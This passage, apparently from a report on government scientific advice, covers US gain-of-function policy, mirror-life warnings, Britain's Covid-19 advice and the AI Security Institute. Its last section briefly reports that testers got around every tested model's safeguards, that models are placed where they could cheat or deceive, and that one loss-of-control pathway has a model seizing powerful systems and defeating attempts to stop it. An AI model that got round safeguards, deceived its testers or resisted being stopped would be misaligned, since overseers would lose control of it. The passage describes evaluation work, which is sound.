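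Patterson had a point, since advisers should change their minds when the evidence changes. But the session was closed, so outsiders could not check whether the briefing was balanced, and the agency that set the agenda had paid for the research. That arrangement would have made people suspicious even if the officials had acted properly. The papers have caused no known harm in the fourteen years since, but that is weak evidence against a rare danger.

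The dispute led to a rule. On the day the March meeting opened, the government issued its first policy requiring federal agencies to look for dual-use risks in research they funded, according to a list in the National Academies' *Official Statements*. The policy covered 15 pathogens and toxins, and it moved consideration of the risks to before the work was finished, as the Fink committee had wanted.

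### The 2014 pause and the study it led to

After November 2012 the NSABB did not meet for almost two years. In July 2014 NIH dismissed 11 of its 23 members by email, including nearly everyone who had taken part in the H5N1 debate, as Begley and Morgan (2014) reported for Reuters. NIH called this routine rotation and said it had already renewed the members' terms several times. The dismissals came at a bad time, two days after officials released an investigation into safety failures at CDC, where scientists had accidentally contaminated samples of a mild bird flu with a deadly one and shipped them to another laboratory.

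In October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, and asked the newly reshaped NSABB to recommend a way of judging such experiments. Ritterson and Casagrande, who both worked for the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific, write in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* (2017) that NIH hired the firm to assess the risks and benefits.

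Gryphon's method resembled Rasmussen's for reactors. Its analysts listed accidents that could infect a worker, such as spills, torn gloves and equipment failures, and estimated how often each would happen. They then simulated whether an infection would die out or spread. Laboratories had published so little about their mistakes that the analysts had to use some rates of human error from other industries. They therefore concentrated on how much an experiment would add to the risk of working with the natural virus, because they could estimate that increase more confidently than the total risk.

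*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites Gryphon's estimate that accidents in American research of this kind have a 0.002% to 0.1% chance of causing a global pandemic each year. Gryphon projected 4 million to 80 million deaths if a natural influenza strain escaped and spread. Multiplying the two ranges gives an expected toll of 80 to 80,000 deaths a year.

### From four infections to 33 billion years

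Other estimates differed far more. The public health researchers Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance of a pandemic at 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory per year. They published this estimate in *Moratorium on Research Intended to Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), which they also submitted to the NSABB. Fouchier's estimate for his own laboratory was less than once in 33 billion years. The first estimate is at least three million times higher than the second, although both started from the same CDC records.

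Those records covered 2,044 laboratory-years of work with dangerous pathogens in American laboratories from 2004 to 2010. They included four infections in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level. That is a rate of about 0.2% a year for each laboratory. To get their result, Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied this rate by a 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker would start a wider outbreak.

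In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), Fouchier counted people instead of laboratories, for a total of 70,000 person-years. None of the infections involved a virus, so he started with a rate below 1 infection per 70,000 person-years and adjusted it for the precautions in Rotterdam. The table follows his calculation and uses his highest figure for onward spread.

| Step | Multiply by | Result per year |
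|---|---|---|
| Infections per worker | | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Airtight cabinets, training and protective equipment | 0.1 (assumed) | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Vaccination | 0.35 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 0.2 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Infected worker starts an outbreak | 0.6 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Vaccinated, treated worker sheds less virus | 0.01 (assumed) | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Quarantine | 0.01 (assumed) | 6 × 10⁻¹² |
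| Virus spreads less easily than pandemic influenza | 0.5 (assumed) | 3 × 10⁻¹² |
| Ten workers | 10 | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The final estimate is once in 33 billion years. Without any allowance for precautions, the accident records would have given about once in 12,000 years. The two largest inputs are the assumed hundredfold reductions for shedding and quarantine, which together make the estimated risk 10,000 times smaller. Without them, the estimate would be once in 3.3 million years.

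Multiplying also treats the precautions as independent, but some are not. The drugs and the quarantine both depend on someone noticing the exposure. If one exposure in ten goes unnoticed, both measures fail in those cases, and the estimate becomes about once in 650 million years, or 50 times as often. Flooding caused the same kind of common-cause failure in the generators at Fukushima.

In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) also objected to the infection rate used as a starting point. By the rule of three, a record of no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a rate of up to 0.15% a year, not much lower than the 0.2% they had used. They added that high-security laboratories in several other countries had reported accidental infections, and that many infections go unreported.

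Fouchier was right that his critics based their estimate on average laboratories handling other germs, so it probably overstates the risk in a laboratory as careful as his. But a government must also regulate careless laboratories, and his own estimate is too small to believe. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that his argument has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, the lower of his critics' figures. The formula of Ord and colleagues then gives an overall risk of about 1 in 10 million a year, over 3,000 times his estimate.

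The two sides also disagreed about how deadly an escaped virus would be. Lipsitch and Inglesby allowed for between 2 million and 1.4 billion deaths, according to *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of the debate. Fouchier thought that a virus adapted to ferrets would spread poorly among people and that doctors had missed many mild cases of H5N1. These arguments are reasonable, but nobody could settle them without infecting people.

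### How the advice became rules

In May 2016 the NSABB concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research needed extra review. The White House issued guidance based on this advice in January 2017, and in December the health department set up a review group and ended the pause.

The group had reviewed only three projects by early 2023. Very dangerous experiments may have been rare, but the rules also made them easy to miss. The group saw only projects that a funding agency such as NIH chose to refer, and the rules exempted work on vaccines and on monitoring natural viruses. The department did not name the reviewers, and the public first learned from a 2019 report in Science that the department had allowed Fouchier's and Kawaoka's work to resume.

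The Covid-19 pandemic then made the subject political, because some people suspected that it had begun in a Chinese laboratory and others disputed this. NIH had funded studies in Wuhan that modified bat coronaviruses, and had not referred the studies to the review group. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) noted that the viruses in those studies were only distantly related to the one that causes Covid-19.

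In January 2023 the NSABB recommended much wider reviews. The existing rules applied mainly to pathogens that were already dangerous. The board wanted them to cover any experiment that scientists could reasonably expect to produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, even if the experiment started with a mild one. It also wanted to end the rules' exemptions. The Dispatch reported that many researchers feared the changes would affect work on the common cold and herpesviruses.

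In May 2024, the White House published a compromise policy that extended review to more experiments than before, but fewer than many scientists had feared. Universities had a year to prepare for it. In an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of the New York Times, Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus for clarity but was disappointed that the government would not give the public detailed information about the risky projects.

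### The 2025 order and the 2026 ban

On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. He also ordered an end to federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya said at the signing that such research "does not protect us from pandemics" and could cause one by accident, as Reason (2025) reported. Some researchers welcomed tighter rules, but several experts found the order's wording vague, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

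The science office missed its deadline by more than ten months. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaces the 2024 policy and the earlier ones. It divides research on harmful biological agents into two classes:

- *Dangerous* research aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, and could seriously harm society. Federal agencies may not fund it.
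- *Potentially dangerous* research could lead to one of those outcomes. Agencies may fund it only after a new review body has checked that it does not belong in the first class.

Researchers must classify their own proposals, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of those they declare safe. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. This ban does not apply to researchers at universities without federal money, or to those who design pathogens only on a computer, unless their work involves certain foreign countries or institutions.

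The main question is how officials will interpret the two classes. For an outcome to count as "potential", experts must judge that it has a "non-trivial likelihood", but the policy gives no number. Lipsitch said officials could apply the policy in ways that ranged "from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology warned that broad bans would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The defenders' best answer is that the policy does not prohibit developing vaccines and other essential medical products, but it is often hard to know in advance which basic research will lead to them.

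The agencies that fund the research must create the new review body, and its members will include officials, although the government calls it "independent" and "third-party". An expert quoted by Infection Control Today (2026) asked who would choose the members. The body should still be more open than the 2017 group, because it must publish its members' names and an annual report. The policy told agencies to set it up by mid-October and gave universities until mid-January 2027 to form their own review committees. The suspension Trump ordered in 2025 remains in force until the agencies have issued their guidance and the reviews are working.

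The policy gives the NSABB no role, although federal law still requires the government to have such a board. NIH lists five voting members, out of a maximum of 25, and no meeting since 21 November 2024, so the board gave no formal advice on either the order or the ban. Its last assignment was to advise on AI models and other software that might help someone design a dangerous pathogen, but it has not published a report on the subject.

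NIH also wants to replace its guidelines on recombinant DNA, which date from 1976. The draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would have local biosafety committees oversee research on all biological hazards, regardless of how scientists produced them, and would reduce paperwork for low-risk work. The comment period closed on 19 October.

### A warning about mirror life

In December 2024, scientists warned about the dangers of mirror bacteria, which nobody could yet make. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. Mirror bacteria would use the opposite forms. Chemists can already make some mirror-image proteins, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A whole mirror bacterium is probably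 at least a decade away.

The 38 authors argued that such a bacterium might escape most natural controls. Immune systems and the viruses that prey on bacteria recognise their targets largely by shape, and mirror molecules would have the wrong shape. Most of the bacterium's food would also have the wrong shape, but the authors argued that it might still survive on nutrients that have no handedness, as ordinary bacteria can. Others objected that it was too early to restrict such a remote technology, and that fear of mirror cells could hold back useful work on mirror molecules.

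Nobody can test the central claim without making mirror bacteria, so it rests on an argument, as did the wartime conclusion that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. This time the scientists published their reasoning in a technical report of about 300 pages, and outsiders could look for mistakes before anyone had to decide. Stopping now would also disrupt few people, since no company sells mirror bacteria and few researchers depend on them. In 1974, Berg's committee had to ask colleagues to defer experiments they were ready to do.

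In 2025 UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells. The American policy of July 2026 lists the creation of mirror organisms among the outcomes that make research dangerous, but only in a footnote, which does not mention mirror proteins. The ban does not bind private companies or foreign laboratories without American funding. The NSABB has not advised on mirror life, because it last met three weeks before the warning appeared.

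## Advice in the Covid-19 pandemic, 2016 to 2026

Pandemics ranked high on Britain's national risk register, and officials had written and rehearsed a plan for one, but the plan was for influenza.

### Preparing for influenza

In October 2016 more than 900 people from government, the health service, prisons and local councils spent three days on Exercise Cygnus, a simulation of a severe influenza pandemic. The official report concluded that Britain's plans and resources could not cope with such a pandemic. Officials had fully acted on fewer than half of its 22 lessons when Covid-19 arrived, partly because ministers had moved staff to prepare for a no-deal exit from the European Union. The government did not publish the report until October 2020.

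Cygnus began in the seventh week of an imagined outbreak, when the virus was already widespread. It tested how the country would cope with mass illness and death, but not whether anyone could slow the virus. The influenza strategy of 2011 had the same gap, because officials assumed that nobody could stop a new strain from spreading once it reached Britain. That was probably right for influenza, which passes from one person to the next in about three days. Coronaviruses tend to be slower, so health workers have more time to find and isolate an infected person's contacts. A smaller exercise in February 2016, called Alice, did simulate a coronavirus. One of its action points was to study South Korea's 2015 MERS outbreak, but the national plan stayed the same.

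Heather Hallett, a retired judge, chairs the public inquiry into the pandemic. Her first report, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Resilience and preparedness (Module 1) Report* (2024), concluded that the government had planned for the wrong pandemic. Britain had to build a system for mass testing and contact tracing from scratch, according to The Independent's *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*. Public Health England, the agency that investigated outbreaks, had a budget of £287 million in 2019–20, whereas the government later allocated £37 billion to testing and tracing.

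"The wrong pandemic" is a slightly unfair description, because influenza had caused every major respiratory pandemic of the previous century and was a sensible disease to plan for. The mistake was to assume that a plan for influenza would suit any other pandemic disease.

Hallett also criticised the way advice reached ministers. The expert groups "did not have sufficient freedom and autonomy to express dissenting views", according to her report, as quoted in The Independent. She found that ministers heard too narrow a range of opinion and seldom challenged it. She blamed groupthink and recommended outside "red teams" to challenge the advice (The Independent's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry report calls for ‘radical reform’ in pandemic planning* (2024)), as the Blackett panel had suggested in 2012. Groupthink is hard to prove afterwards, since a committee may agree because the evidence is good. But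 the planners had largely neglected the basic question of whether Britain could stop a virus other than influenza.

### January to March 2020

Patrick Vallance, then the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, called a precautionary meeting of the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) on 22 January 2020. The first full meeting followed on 28 January, according to a modeller's statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). Vallance and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, co-chaired SAGE and chose its first participants largely from experts they already knew.

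By 10 February 2020 SAGE's modelling group, SPI-M-O, thought the virus might already be spreading in Britain. Eight days later SAGE heard that Public Health England could trace the contacts of only five new cases a week, and perhaps 50 if it expanded. On 27 February SAGE agreed a reasonable worst-case scenario in which 80% of the population caught the virus and 1% of those infected died, which is about 536,000 deaths in a country of 67 million. Almost four weeks before the lockdown, ministers therefore had a fair idea of how bad the pandemic could be, but a much poorer idea of how soon it would happen.

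On 3 March the government published a plan to contain the virus and then delay its spread. Italy locked down on 9 March. The next day SAGE judged that Britain was four to five weeks behind Italy. On 12 March the government stopped testing most people outside hospitals and stopped tracing their contacts. On 13 March SAGE recognised that its data were five to seven days old and that Britain had more cases than it had thought.

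SAGE met again on 16 March and advised introducing further measures as soon as possible. Its papers included a study of how restrictions could reduce deaths and pressure on hospitals, according to govdiff's *SAGE meetings, March 2020* (2022). Researchers at Imperial College London published similar work that day, estimating 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody did anything and about 250,000 under the milder strategy the government had been following. That evening Boris Johnson, the prime minister, asked people to avoid unnecessary contact. Schools closed to most children after 20 March, and Johnson announced a compulsory lockdown on 23 March.

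### The doubling time

If infections double every *d* days, they grow in *t* days by a factor of 2 to the power of *t*/*d*. Small differences in *d* soon become large ones:

| Doubling time | Growth in 1 week | Growth in 2 weeks | Growth in 3 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5 times | 25 times | 128 times |
| 5 days | 2.6 times | 7 times | 18 times |
| 6 days | 2.2 times | 5 times | 11 times |

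SAGE's modellers were assuming that infections doubled about every five or six days. The Imperial model, for example, assumed that each infected person infected 2.4 others, and that each round of infections came 6.5 days after the last. Since 2.4 is 2 to the power of 1.26, infections would double every 6.5 ÷ 1.26 days, or about 5.1. Early Chinese data supported assumptions of this kind, and Britain was testing too few people to check them properly.

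Published case counts already suggested faster growth. Britain reported 64 new cases on 8 March and 342 on 14 March, according to HuffPost's *The UK Was Never Four Weeks Behind Italy*. That is a 5.3-fold rise in six days, or a doubling time of about two and a half days. Case counts can rise faster than infections when testing expands, so this was only a rough guide, but it should have cast doubt on a doubling time of five or six days.

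The same arithmetic explains the comparison with Italy. Suppose Italy had 25 times as many infections as Britain. Britain would be 28 days behind if infections doubled every six days, but only 14 days behind if they doubled every three.

The mistake was more harmful because any measure took time to work. On 20 March SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020) put the doubling time of intensive-care cases at three to five days and warned that new measures would take two to three weeks to affect admissions. If infections had been doubling every three days, admissions would rise 25-fold in two weeks or 128-fold in three before a lockdown affected them. The modellers thought it very likely that London would run out of intensive-care capacity by the end of the month whatever ministers did. By SAGE's next meeting the estimated doubling time had narrowed to three to four days, according to minutes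 released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024).

Vallance told MPs in July 2020 that SAGE had changed its advice in mid-March because it learned that the doubling time was three days instead of six or seven. *Patrick Vallance's faulty memory*, a 2020 post on the blog julesandjames, disputes his dates. The minutes of 16 March still give a doubling time of five to six days, so SAGE seems to have asked for more measures before it accepted the faster figure. If so, other evidence, such as case numbers and the threat to hospitals, was enough to change its advice.

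SAGE's consensus minutes may have hidden uncertainty. After the 2009 pandemic, Deirdre Hine recommended giving ministers "a unified, rounded statement of scientific advice", and SAGE responded by issuing minutes that recorded a consensus. Whitty told the inquiry that such a statement should show the spread of opinion where there was one. But SAGE's estimate that cases were doubling every "five to six days" left out values that the available data could not exclude. Leon Danon, a modeller at the University of Bristol, told the inquiry that researchers from two London institutions dominated the modelling group and that this made its advice less robust. Comparing several models is less likely to reveal errors when the modellers share assumptions.

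The advisers could have given better advice without knowing the true doubling time. If three days and six days were both plausible, acting a week too early would mean a week of unnecessary restrictions, while acting a week too late could mean five times as many infections and probably a longer lockdown. Applying that argument to every new virus would be dangerous, as the vaccination programme of 1976 suggests, but by March 2020 hospitals in northern Italy were already overwhelmed.

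The wrong doubling time explains much, but not all, of the delay. John Edmunds, one of the modellers, told the inquiry that his group had been slow to study lockdowns in detail because it was unclear whether such radical measures were "politically acceptable". The scientists had also hoped that milder restrictions would produce a manageable wave over the summer. According to the BBC, Vallance later said they had been "wrong" to think they could control the epidemic so precisely.

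### Hallett's second report

Hallett published her findings on the government's decisions in November 2025. She called the response of all four British governments "too little, too late", according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025). She rejected the view that the lockdown of 23 March was a mistake, because by then the governments had clear advice to impose it. But she thought that earlier restrictions might have shortened the lockdown or made it unnecessary, and that once it was unavoidable it should have started a week sooner. Starting then would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020.

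This estimate matches one that Edward Knock and colleagues at Imperial published in *Science Translational Medicine* in 2021. In their model, an earlier lockdown reduced deaths in England's first wave from 48,600 to 25,600 (95% range 15,900 to 38,400). It could therefore have saved anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000 lives. The inquiry's announcement gave only the central figure.

A reduction of about half means slightly less than one doubling during the week of delay. At a constant three-day doubling time, the reduction would have been 80%. The model's smaller figure makes sense if people had already begun to avoid one another after 16 March.

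Some critics go further and argue that this voluntary change caused most of the fall in infections. Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, worked backwards from the dates of deaths and concluded that infections had probably begun to fall before the lockdown. If he is right, starting the compulsory lockdown earlier would have saved fewer people, though starting the voluntary measures earlier might still have saved many. Another objection is that the count stops on 1 July, and some of the people spared in the spring would have caught the virus in the winter, although by then doctors had better treatments and vaccines were on their way. Acting a week earlier would very likely have saved thousands of lives, but the number depends heavily on the model.

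In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (2025), Hallett was less critical of SAGE than of ministers, and wrote that it had provided high-quality advice under intense pressure. SAGE met 105 times in about two years, and more than 350 scientists contributed, most of them unpaid. It was designed for short emergencies, and departments overwhelmed it with requests, some too vague and others asking for more detail than the evidence could support. Whitty thought a central office should have sorted the requests from the start.

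The larger problem was that ministers did not tell SAGE what they were trying to achieve. In a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), one modeller wrote that ministers should have said whether they wanted advice on wider economic effects. He also wrote that in late 2020 he had inferred the government's aim from its public slogans. SAGE could not tell ministers whether a week of closed schools was worth a given number of lives, but it could have compared more options if it had known which ones they would consider.

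Pagel argues in *The UK Covid Inquiry has laid bare* that the report shows politicians playing down SAGE's advice or refusing to believe it. This interpretation fits the autumn of 2020 better than early March, when the advisers themselves had misjudged how fast the epidemic was spreading.

### Following the science

Ministers often said that they were "following the science". According to a submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the phrase obscured the difference between advising and deciding. It also made the scientists look responsible for choices that were partly about money, schools and civil liberties. The claim was not always true, either. In the summer of 2020 the Treasury subsidised restaurant meals without first consulting Vallance or Whitty.

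At first, outsiders could not compare the advice with the decisions, because the government kept SAGE's minutes and members' names secret. In April 2020 the Guardian reported that Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief political adviser, had attended SAGE meetings with Ben Warner, a data scientist who worked for him. Downing Street said Cummings had gone to listen and had sometimes asked questions. Bloomberg News reported that he had pushed for faster action at one meeting in March.

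There is a reasonable case for letting officials attend SAGE, because they learn how strong the evidence is and can tell scientists which policies are possible. SAGE distinguishes participants, who debate the science, from observers, who may only clarify points or ask questions, and Hallett supported officials attending as observers. But a powerful political adviser can influence a discussion without saying much, and scientists may avoid recommending what they think the prime minister will refuse. Because of the secrecy, the public could not judge whether this had happened.

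David King, Government Chief Scientific Adviser from 2000 to 2007, responded by founding a rival group, Independent SAGE. It held its first meeting on 4 May 2020 and broadcast it online. The government published a list of SAGE participants the same day and began publishing minutes regularly on 29 May. The House of Commons science committee, whose report Lowry (2021) reproduces, regretted the initial delays but welcomed the steady publication that followed.

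Independent SAGE could choose its own questions, and it explained its reasoning in public every week. It was less independent in another sense, because it campaigned for particular policies, including an attempt to eliminate the virus from Britain. Some critics thought its name misled people into treating it as an official body. It lacked SAGE's access to unpublished government data, although some of its members also advised SAGE's subgroups. It was most useful as a critic of SAGE and would have been a poor replacement for it.

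On 21 September 2020, SAGE put a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown on a list of measures to consider immediately, but the government chose weaker ones. When the minutes were published on 12 October, the public could see for the first time that ministers had declined SAGE's advice, and the opposition called for a circuit-breaker the next day. Johnson resisted a lockdown until 5 November, when England began its second. Hallett thought an earlier circuit-breaker might have shortened or prevented the second lockdown.

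### The Vaccine Taskforce

The government set up the Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020 at Vallance's suggestion. Its head, Kate Bingham, was a venture capitalist who specialised in drug companies, and she reported directly to Johnson. She brought together scientists, manufacturing experts and civil servants who could choose a vaccine and quickly negotiate for it, subject to ministers' approval. SAGE, by contrast, could not spend money or sign contracts.

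The taskforce had to order vaccines before anyone knew which would work, so it bought several. If each of seven candidates had a 20% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance of at least one working would be 1 − 0.8⁷, or 79%. But vaccines of the same type may fail for the same reason, a problem that also undermined the safety estimates for reactors. The taskforce reduced this risk by choosing vaccines of four different types. By the end of 2020 it had arranged to buy 357 million doses, over five for every person in Britain.

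Britain began vaccinating on 8 December 2020, after becoming the first country to approve a fully tested Covid-19 vaccine. The government's Vaccine Taskforce had ordered seven vaccines in case some failed, so using only three in the main programme was consistent with its plan.

The arrangement's weaknesses were that Johnson appointed Bingham without an open competition and that her firm invested in the industry she was buying from. Her expertise came from the same career as her potential conflicts of interest, so excluding everyone with industry links would have excluded most people who knew how to do the job. The government also kept responsibilities usefully separate. The taskforce bought vaccines, the medicines regulator decided whether they were safe, and an expert committee advised on who should get them first.

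### Other countries

On 29 January 2020 the White House created a coronavirus task force made up mainly of senior officials. On 25 February Nancy Messonnier of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention warned Americans that the virus would spread in their communities and that disruption might be severe. Share prices fell, President Trump was angry, and the next day he put Vice President Mike Pence in charge of the task force. Scientists such as Anthony Fauci advised it and also appeared beside the president at televised briefings, where they had to choose between correcting him and keeping their access to him.

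PCAST, the president's outside advisory council, played almost no part in advising on the pandemic. It could have studied the pandemic in public, but the White House did not ask it to. Trump had revived the council only in late 2019, and its main report of June 2020 was about American leadership in AI, quantum computing and other new industries. Former members of President Obama's PCAST formed their own group and published advice on the pandemic, much as King had done in Britain.

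Sweden gave its experts far more control. Its constitution stops ministers from directing how agencies decide individual cases, and the government generally followed the Public Health Agency, whose chief epidemiologist was Anders Tegnell. The agency relied mostly on voluntary measures. In 2022 an official commission judged that approach broadly right, but said that Sweden should have acted more firmly in early 2020 and that the government had depended too much on one agency. Sweden had roughly ten times as many deaths per person as Norway in the first wave, but its excess mortality over the whole pandemic was among the lowest in Europe, so comparisons depend greatly on the dates and countries chosen.

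Taiwan and South Korea had changed their institutions after earlier outbreaks. Taiwan set up a national command centre after SARS in 2003 and began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019. After 186 cases of MERS in 2015, South Korea gave officials powers to approve tests quickly and trace contacts using phone and payment records. It approved its first Covid-19 test on 4 February 2020. By the end of that year Taiwan had recorded seven deaths, South Korea about 900 and Britain more than 70,000. Both Asian countries had large outbreaks in 2022, but by then most people had been offered a vaccine. Some of their methods would be hard to copy in Britain, where many voters might object to the police or health officials reading their payment records.

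These cases suggest that experience helps, but comparing two countries cannot show how much of the difference came from their advisers. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and Britain second for preparedness, but a 2022 Lancet study of 177 countries found that such scores did not predict how many people caught Covid-19. Countries with greater trust in government and in other people tended to have fewer infections, though this is a correlation and trust may partly reflect other strengths. The study did not isolate the effect of scientific advice.

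The four parts of the United Kingdom make a closer comparison, because they all drew on SAGE. In autumn 2020 Scotland quickly introduced strict local measures and avoided a nationwide lockdown, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*. Wales received advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, but did not start its two-week "firebreak" until 23 October. Northern Ireland closed down for four weeks, although its advisers had recommended six. The governments clearly made different decisions on similar advice, though differences in population and the spread of the virus also mattered.

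According to New Zealand's current health minister, a royal commission found that ministers had kept some restrictions longer than public health advice supported, and had given too little weight to jobs and everyday life (New Zealand Government, *Government responds to COVID-19 Inquiry*, 2026). The health minister is a political opponent of the government whose decisions the commission criticised.

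### The British government's response

In its *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (March 2026), the Cabinet Office broadly agreed with Hallett's recommendations. Science advisers from Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland will now be invited to SAGE from the start of an emergency. The Cabinet Office has also drafted plans for a central taskforce to run the response to a long pandemic. If the taskforce works as Hallett intended, scientists should get clearer requests and a better idea of what ministers want.

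The government was more cautious about recruitment and openness. Hallett wanted regular open calls for experts to join a register for SAGE. The Government Office for Science already keeps a register and promised to refresh it, but treats open calls as a "longer-term ambition" because sorting applications could take a lot of work. Hallett also wanted governments to publish technical advice routinely and at the earliest opportunity, unless there was a good reason not to. Under the current guidance, the government will publish SAGE's papers and minutes "as and when appropriate", and the Cabinet Office added that ministers might withhold advice if releasing it could cause harm.

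Withholding advice would sometimes be justified, such as when it might help someone planning an attack. But the wording lets ministers decide when embarrassing advice is too risky to publish. New Zealand's government has set itself a firmer rule for future pandemics, which is to publish within five working days the advice behind any major decision affecting individual rights.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its most recent report, the *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026), on 19 November, and its final report is due by summer 2027. In autumn 2025 the government held Exercise Pegasus, a national pandemic rehearsal that tested parts of the new taskforce. The government aims to publish the lessons this winter, whereas it kept those of Cygnus secret for more than three years.

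## Scientific advice on AI in Britain, Europe and the United Nations, 2016 to 2026

Advisers on advanced AI have no past catastrophe to study, whereas advisers on Covid-19 could compare the virus with earlier ones. The systems that AI advisers assess may also be obsolete within a year.

### From biased algorithms to loss of control

The Government Office for Science published its first report on AI, *Artificial intelligence: opportunities and implications for the future of decision making*, in November 2016, when Mark Walport was Government Chief Scientific Adviser (GCSA). The report was about machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following rules that a programmer has written. It covered productivity, jobs, privacy, and decisions that were biased or that nobody could explain. It gave no estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, although two years earlier Walport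 had published a chapter that named advanced AI as a possible threat to human survival. These priorities were sensible in 2016, when the best systems could beat a champion at the board game Go but could not write competent letters.

The office considered catastrophe directly in *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, a paper for the summit that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. "Frontier" AI means the most capable general-purpose models. The paper found too little evidence to rule out that a future system might threaten humanity's existence if people controlled it badly, but noted that many experts considered this very unlikely. For this to happen, according to the paper, a model would need to gain control of something powerful, such as weapons or financial systems, and then defeat people's attempts to stop it. These steps outline an event tree like Rasmussen's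 for reactors, but the paper did not estimate their probabilities.

The paper also described five possible worlds in 2030, without estimating how likely any of them was. In the first, anyone can use very capable but unpredictable models, and serious accidents and misuse follow. In the second, AI puts many people out of work. The third is a "Wild West" of moderately capable systems that criminals exploit. In the fourth, a company builds a system that can do almost anything and seems safe, but nobody can be sure that it is. In the fifth, AI disappoints.

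Sunak repeated both points in a speech that October, saying that humanity might lose control of AI "in the most unlikely but extreme cases", but that people did not need to lose sleep over it yet. But "very unlikely" could mean 1 in 20 or 1 in a million, which would justify very different amounts of spending.

In July 2026 the office published another five scenarios, which it described as "a structured way of exploring plausible AI futures" (Aldane, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*). Officials can use such a set to check whether a policy would still work if AI developed faster or slower than they expect. This avoids the problem with Britain's pandemic plan, which assumed a single disease. But a minister cannot work out how much to spend from scenarios alone. If a precaution helps in only one of the five scenarios, an official might treat that scenario as having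 a 20% chance, which no expert has claimed, or might ignore the precaution because it is useless in the other four.

The national risk documents have been even less specific. The National Risk Register of August 2023 called AI a "chronic" risk, meaning long-term rather than sudden, and gave disinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness as examples. The government's separate analysis of long-term risks in July 2025 also covered AI. Neither document placed AI on the grid of likelihood against impact, so the public has never seen a reasonable worst-case scenario for it. The classified assessment may be more specific. Departments plan mainly for the risks on the grid, though there is a good argument for leaving out a danger as vague and fast-changing as AI, because the grid was designed for floods and power cuts.

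### A body that runs its own tests

Unlike Britain's earlier advisers on AI, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models itself. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 Downing Street meeting at which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Sunak that AI was advancing faster than even they had expected. Sunak gave a new taskforce £100 million and announced at Bletchley that it would become a permanent institute.

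To test a model, AISI's researchers ask it questions that a biologist or chemist would find hard, to see whether it could help someone make a weapon. They give it tools and tell it to break into practice computer networks. They also try to get it to break its safety rules, and they put it in situations where it could cheat or deceive, to see whether it does.

Some of the results are simple enough for a minister to follow over time. To track hacking ability, researchers rate each task by how long it would take a human expert, then find the longest tasks a model can usually complete. According to *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026), AISI found that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then have improved even faster. The length grows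 almost threefold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and more than fivefold if it doubles every five. SAGE's modellers learned in March 2020 how much damage an out-of-date doubling time can do, and AISI has been revising its estimate.

AISI also tests the companies' safeguards, which lets it discover things that a committee reading only published papers could not. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 said that AISI's experts had found ways around the safeguards of every system they had tested. However, the time they needed rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart.

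AISI has reported funding of about £66 million a year, hundreds of times the budget of the American biosecurity board, the NSABB. The November 2026 Budget added £500 million for AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The announcement did not specify how much would go to AISI.

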